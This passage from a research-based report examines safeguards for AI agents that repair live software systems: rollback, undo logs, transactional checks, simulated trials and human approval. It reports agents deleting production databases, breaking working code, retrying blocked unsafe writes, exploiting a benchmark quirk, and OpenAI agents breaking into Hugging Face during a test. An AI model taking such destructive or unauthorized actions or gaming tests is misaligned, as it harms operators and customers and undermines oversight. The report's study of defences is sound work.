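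Repeated repair seems to work best on small, isolated faults. *Detect–Repair–Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports the clearest gains when a model repaired a single file. Across a whole project, later rounds often dealt with the side effects of earlier ones. Successive changes can also make code harder to repair later. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) reports that agents tend to add new logic to already complicated functions instead of dividing the work into simpler ones.

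Repairing something that isn't broken is riskier still, because there is no loss to avoid. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten secure programs and repeatedly asked GPT-4o to improve them. After five rounds, the number of critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%. Requests for new features led to 158 vulnerabilities of all kinds over ten rounds, and even requests for better security led to 38. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026), GPT-4o's revisions also made security worse 28.6% of the time, even when the prompts explicitly asked for secure code. Current models would surely do better than GPT-4o, which is now very old, but the coding agents that broke working programs after false alarms in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment included much newer models.

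### Agents as first responders

Companies that run online services usually have an engineer on call to deal with alarms at any hour. In August 2026 the software engineer Boris Tane argued in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that agents should take over as first responders. Tane (2026) says companies have designed their whole alarm system around the shortage of human attention, so alarms wake an engineer only for large problems. An agent could read every log line, notice that a queue is slightly longer than usual, and investigate several explanations at once. It would call an engineer only for a truly new problem, and would have the evidence ready. Tane is building a company on this idea.

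In terms of the formula, Tane expects agents to cut the cost of delay and avoid more of the loss by catching problems early. Knight's 97 unread emails are a good example of what he has in mind. His proposal is more cautious than it sounds, because he allows some automatic fixes but wants most investigations to end in a proposed code change that an engineer accepts or rejects.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He accepts that agents will fix many incidents, but he worries about the complex one that they can't fix. In that scenario, the agents try anyway and make it worse, and people join only after several failed attempts. Those people then have to understand the original fault and everything the agents have changed since, and they may even have to fight agents that are still trying to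 help.

Hochstein predicts this but doesn't report a case of it. He bases the prediction partly on aviation accidents in which automatic control systems behaved in ways the crew didn't expect, and partly on an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test. He takes that incident as evidence that agents can pursue a goal in ways no colleague would, which makes their changes hard for an engineer to reconstruct. He also expects models to become harder to predict as they become more capable.

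Both could be right, because Tane is mostly describing the common incidents and Hochstein the rare expensive one. They still disagree about whether an agent will know when to stop and call someone. The evidence on blind spots favors Hochstein, because a problem that an agent has misread doesn't look new to it. When Claude mistook Anthropic's cache fault for a rise in demand and recommended more servers, Tane's rule would have given it no reason to call anybody.

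However, Hochstein's scenario requires agents that can change the live system without asking. If Claude can only recommend adding servers, a bad recommendation wastes some of an engineer's time. If Claude can add them itself, the engineer also has to work out which changes came from the original fault and which from Claude's attempted repair.

Tane suggests an inexpensive trial. For two weeks, an agent with read-only access posts its diagnosis of one noisy alarm before any engineer looks at it, and the team counts how often an engineer reaches a conclusion the agent missed. This would be a good test of diagnosis, but it wouldn't show how much damage the agent would do if it could act, and two weeks of one noisy alarm probably won't include the kind of incident that worries Hochstein.

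Some field data come from Anthropic, which sells Claude. In the company's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes using Claude as the first responder when Anthropic's system for building and testing code fails. Claude posted its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opened, and in the fastest cases it named the root cause within 4 minutes. In one incident, about 44 tests had stopped running. Claude traced this to a setting that someone had switched on that morning and said it would be safe to switch off. A colleague switched it off, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal.

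These times measure how quickly Claude produced an analysis. Anthropic doesn't report how long repairs took, how they compared with the period before Claude, or how often a proposed fix did harm. Dynatrace's August survey also suggests that faster analysis doesn't always mean much faster recovery.

People still control most repairs in Anthropic's setup. Claude usually proposes a code change, which an engineer reviews before it takes effect, although a separate agent can automatically increase or reduce the use of a new feature during its release. The stakes are also lower than in the shop. A bad fix to a build system mostly wastes engineers' time, because they can run the build again. The shop's customers can't place yesterday's orders again unless they know the shop lost them.

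## Which safeguards limit the harm of a failed repair?

A safeguard is most useful when it won't fail for the same reason as the agents. The acting agent and the repairing agent can share training, evidence and permissions, and safeguards differ in which of these they avoid. Neither agent has permission to delete a protected backup, and a fixed undo procedure doesn't depend on a model's training. A check inside the database uses current data instead of the agents' older evidence. A human reviewer has different training but often sees only what the agent wrote.

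### Recovery that needs no model

Vanlightly wants recovery to happen outside the agent because an agent can't tell when its picture of a system has drifted away from the real one, as Gemini CLI's had. He doubts that he would want such an agent even to attempt a repair. He suggests borrowing from databases and file systems, whose recovery methods don't require a diagnosis. He lists four, which would help the shop to different degrees:

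- A journal records every operation before it runs. If the journal also keeps the old values, a script can put `ship_to` back. If it keeps only the command, an engineer can see what happened but has nothing to restore.
- Versioned data keeps the earlier state next to the new one, so the old addresses would still exist after the migration.
- An append-only log never overwrites an entry. The shop's address logs would be enough to rebuild the whole column if the shop didn't delete the older ones.
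- A read-only backup survives an agent that tries to delete it, but it holds only last night's addresses.

The shop has to set up safeguards before anything goes wrong, and they help only if the agent can't delete them. Grigorev, whose automatic backups vanished along with his database, now keeps copies that Terraform doesn't manage, in storage that retains earlier versions of each file. Every night a script tests the latest backup by building a new database from it and counting the rows in a table, then keeps the new database on standby.

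That count shows that the backup works, but not that its contents are right. If the shop's migration had run unnoticed just before the nightly backup, that backup would contain every customer but no `ship_to`, and the count would still pass. The shop would also need an older backup.

Railway, where PocketOS lost its database, now holds every volume deletion for 48 hours, including those a program sends directly. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also delays deleting the backups. Neither delay would help the shop, because it lost one column, not a whole volume.

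In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends leaving critical changes to scripts, which can write an "undo file" with the original state or the exact inverse operation. The shop's agent could still decide to drop the `ship_to` column, but the script would save it first.

None of these methods can undo effects outside the system. Vanlightly gives the example of an email, which nobody can unsend once the wrong person has read it. Similarly, restoring `ship_to` would correct the address for the next parcel but wouldn't retrieve one that a stranger has already opened.

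### Undoing and retrying

When an action can't be reversed exactly, a compensating action may still cancel its effect. A shop can't unsend a parcel, but it can refund the customer or ask the courier to redirect the parcel.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that handles an agent's failed actions. RAC logs each action the agent takes through its tools. If one fails and the fault looks temporary, RAC waits and tries again. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model for another way to do the same thing. If that fails too, it compensates for each completed action in the log, starting with the latest. It then adds an account of these steps to the agent's context window.

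On customer-service tasks, RAC raised a plain agent's success rate from 82% to 97% for an airline and from 45% to 99% for a phone company. Declining a task and leaving nothing half done also counted as success. Perera and colleagues then added failures that the instructions didn't mention. In the hardest scenario, the agent had to book flights for three people, the third booking always failed, and the agent had to cancel the first two. Plain agents failed all six runs. With RAC, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in two of three runs, but the stronger GPT-5.4 failed all three. Three runs are too few to say much about either model.

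In most of the tests, RAC still relied on a language model to work out which action reverses which, although developers can specify the pairs themselves. When RAC finds no compensating action, it treats the original action as having nothing to reverse, which is correct for a command that prints a message but not for one that ships a parcel. RAC also starts only after an error, so it would not have started by itself in the shop's migration, where every command succeeded. The shop would have had to write a separate instruction describing the kind of mistake to look for.

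STRATUS judges the state of the whole system instead. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, define the severity of a failure as a weighted sum:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

Before a repair, STRATUS records the state of the system. One agent then runs a batch of up to 20 commands while no other agent can write. If severity is higher afterwards, or the system has crashed, a second agent, the "undo agent", reverses the commands by working back through a list, which requires no judgement. The repairing agent can then try another plan, up to nine times. STRATUS also blocks any command it can't reverse, or replaces it with one it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. A rule like that would have prevented the shop's original loss.

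Chen and colleagues tested the value of undoing on 13 simulated cloud failures, using GPT-4o:

| Version of STRATUS | Failures repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Retries, each starting from the state the last one left | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Retries, each starting after an undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

Retrying without a clean start repaired only one more failure, probably because each failed attempt left the system harder to fix. A current model would need fewer retries, but it would benefit from a clean start for the same reason. On a second benchmark, STRATUS repaired half of 18 failures, but in eight of the problems it took advantage of a quirk of the test, in which the fault didn't return after a restart.

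The severity score is the weak point for the shop. If the repairing agent pointed the warehouse software at `address`, the alert would clear, the score would fall, and STRATUS would keep the change. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that actions affecting an application's own data or the outside world are difficult to undo perfectly.

There is little evidence from real use about safeguards such as rollback. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of published research, finds that the evidence for rollback and similar practices in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, with only one study from production.

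### Checks at the moment of writing

Suppose the shop's agent is rebuilding `ship_to` from the logs. It reads a customer's last known address, but the customer enters a new one before the agent writes to the field. The logged address was correct when the agent read it, but the agent's write now replaces the new address with the old one.

A database can close this gap with a transaction, a group of operations that either all take effect or all fail. The transaction checks a condition, such as "`ship_to` is still empty for this customer", and makes the change only if it holds. No other program can alter the record between the check and the change.

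In a simulation, Zheng, Li and colleagues found that a second source of evidence helped more than a second model. They also tested such checks on a live database, running 216 episodes across 12 tasks, like migrating a table or restarting a failed job, while a separate program changed the data.

| Check before the change | Unsafe changes | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8% | 79.2% |
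| Two models reading the same stored copy | 9.3% | 48.6% |
| Two models, one reading the live database | 5.6% | 40.7% |
| Part of the safety condition, inside the transaction | 13.0% | 81.0% |
| Full safety condition, inside the transaction | 0% | 81.0% |

In 36 episodes, the other program's change was timed to fall between the last check and the write. Every policy that relied only on models let through the same 12 unsafe changes. The full condition let through none, and the partial condition let through nine, all of which broke rules it didn't cover, such as those on withdrawn approvals.

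This is the best result for any safeguard here. The check took only milliseconds, while the models' votes took about six seconds on a laptop and blocked many good changes. But zero in 216 is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.4%, and the test used one small database with one competing program.

The condition also has to check the facts that matter to the repair. A common shortcut is to give each record a version number and block the write if the number has changed. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, found that this blocked 80% of writes when something harmless had changed at the same time, while a condition that named the relevant facts blocked none. In the shop, the version check would block the repair of an address because the customer had corrected a phone number.

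The shortcut is riskier still if the agent supplies the version number, because the check looks independent but relies on the agent's own output. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one it had seen. Across three small models, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe change because the wrong number happened to match the new version. There were no unsafe changes when the surrounding program kept the number instead.

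Even a good condition covers only the hazards its writer thought of. Zheng, Long and colleagues tested five hazards that their written conditions didn't cover, such as deleting a file just after another job had started to use it, and all five got through every time. The shop's condition that `ship_to` must be empty would protect a customer's new address, but it wouldn't stop an agent from filling the column with billing addresses.

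A blocked agent may try again. When the error message reported only that the version had changed and included an out-of-date copy of the data, the models retried the unsafe change 48.2% of the time. When it named the failed condition and included the current value, they retried 1.6% of the time. The database would have blocked these retries too, but a clear error message prevents many of them.

When a request succeeds but its reply is lost, as in UndoBench, a retry can repeat the action. The usual safeguard is a request identifier. The agent's program attaches a unique label to each request, and the service stores the label with its reply. If the same label arrives again, the service sends the stored reply without repeating the action. In the live-database test by Zheng, Li and colleagues, this prevented a duplicate in all 96 retried requests.

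The label for each of the shop's replacement parcels should come from the original order number. If each session invents its own labels, a new repairing agent that starts the list again will send every customer a second replacement. The label doesn't protect against a wrong address, because the service will still send one parcel there.

### Trying the repair on a copy

An operator can first test an agent's repair where a mistake would do no harm. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardedAct, a system that tests each proposed repair on a simulated copy of an online service. A language model ranks possible repairs of five permitted kinds, such as restarting a service or rolling back its settings. The simulator replays five minutes of recent measurements, applies the repair, and tracks the effects for a simulated minute.

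From this it calculates a "blast radius", B, which is larger when the repair slows down busy services or makes them fail. GuardedAct then scores how safely an operator could reverse the repair:

rollback confidence = 1 − (B ÷ largest B among the candidates) × (1 − reversibility)

GuardedAct runs a repair automatically if its score is at least 0.6 and otherwise sends it to a human. The score depends on the repair's predicted blast radius and its reversibility, which is fixed at 0.10 for a restart and 0.90 for a rollback of settings. A restart with the largest blast radius scores 0.10, so a human decides. A rollback of settings never scores below 0.90, so it always runs automatically, however much damage the simulator predicts. That seems too permissive, given that Knight Capital's rollback made its failure worse.

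Cai and colleagues injected five kinds of fault into a test version of a social network, 100 times each. With GuardedAct, the service recovered in 87.4% of trials, compared with 64.0% when the model's repairs ran directly. The share of healthy services that a repair damaged fell from 25.6% to 5.2%. Limiting the model to five kinds of repair accounted for more than half of that reduction, and alone lowered the share to 14.2%.

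The simulation added about eight seconds to each repair, which hardly matters. The larger drawback is that 35% of the actions went to a human. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the rate of harm from 12% to under 2%, but human involvement rose from 5% to 80% and recoveries fell from 94% to 65%.

Cai and colleagues point out that a repair can look safe in the copy, target the wrong service, and still run. The shop's problem is worse because a copy of its systems would contain the warehouse software but no courier and no front doors. Pointing the software at `address` would work there. If whoever built the copy gave each test customer a single address, even comparing the two columns would reveal no error, because the copy would contain the agent's false assumption. Last month's real orders would make a better test, because the shop could compare the labels the software prints with the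 addresses where the courier delivered.

### Deciding whether to act at all

An agent that must produce a repair will do so even when it should wait. In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) let a repair program gather more evidence, call a human, or do nothing instead. Each of these options causes some delay but lowers the chance of harm.

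The program first scores every repair for how far its effects could spread, how hard it would be to reverse, and how uncertain the outcome is. It rejects any repair that exceeds the limit on any of these scores, however promising the repair looks. It then ranks the remaining repairs, partly by what worked in the eight most similar past incidents. Finally, it compares the best repair with the benefit of calling an engineer, which depends on how busy the engineers are, how important the service is, and how certain the diagnosis is.

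The test used Train Ticket, a practice booking system made of 41 services, with 11 kinds of injected fault. The program's repairs failed or made things worse in 11.2% of cases, compared with 18.3% for a fixed list of responses and 21.4% for a language model with no risk check. The program called a human in 36.5% of cases. It resolved 78.6% of incidents, compared with 76.1% for the fixed list, but those successes include incidents that humans resolved after a call.

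An operator can set a budget for bad repairs. When Dai and colleagues tightened it from 20% to 5%, the actual rate of bad repairs fell from 16.2% to 7.8%, while calls to humans rose from 18.4% to 48.2%. The rate still exceeded the 5% budget, and in the main test it also exceeded a 10% budget, so an operator should treat the budget as a target rather than a guarantee.

Wrong diagnoses weakened the safeguard but didn't make it useless. When 30% of the diagnoses were random, bad repairs rose to 15.1%. The program could still reject a drastic repair because its risk scores didn't depend entirely on the diagnosis.

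In the shop, the program would probably stop an agent from restoring last night's backup over the live database, because nobody could reverse that. Pointing the warehouse software at `address` would look much safer, because it changes one setting in one program and an engineer could change it back in a minute. The uncertainty score might not help either. It measures disagreement among five predictors that all learned from the same past incidents, so they could all make the same mistake.

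The program also calls people less often when they are busy. That saves their attention for the hardest cases, but engineers are busiest during a large outage, when a bad automatic repair could do the most damage. Calling them less often then would make it more likely that people join only after several failed repairs, as in Hochstein's scenario.

### What a human approval adds

The experiments on GuardedAct and on risk-constrained repair both send about a third of decisions to people, but neither measures how often those people approve a bad repair. Zheng, Li and colleagues likewise count every decision passed to a human as safe. These results therefore assume that the human is reliable.

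Grigorev let the agent run the command that deleted his database because its argument for using Terraform "looked logical". He now reads a list of the planned changes before he runs any command. The list comes from Terraform, not the agent, so it would have shown the production database among the planned deletions.

Asking for confirmation doesn't achieve this by itself. CJ Combs, a consultant interviewed by IT Brew, had a scheduling agent show its proposed meeting and ask whether the user was sure. That works for a meeting because the user knows who they meant to invite. The shop's owner probably doesn't know what `ship_to` is for. If the agent asks for permission to "remove one redundant column", the owner will say yes, and the shop will have a record that a human approved the mistake.

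The owner needs a fact that could prove the agent wrong, such as the number of customers whose `ship_to` differs from their `address`. If `ship_to` were a duplicate, that number would be zero. A fixed script should compute this count whenever anyone proposes to drop a column as redundant, whether or not the agent requests it.
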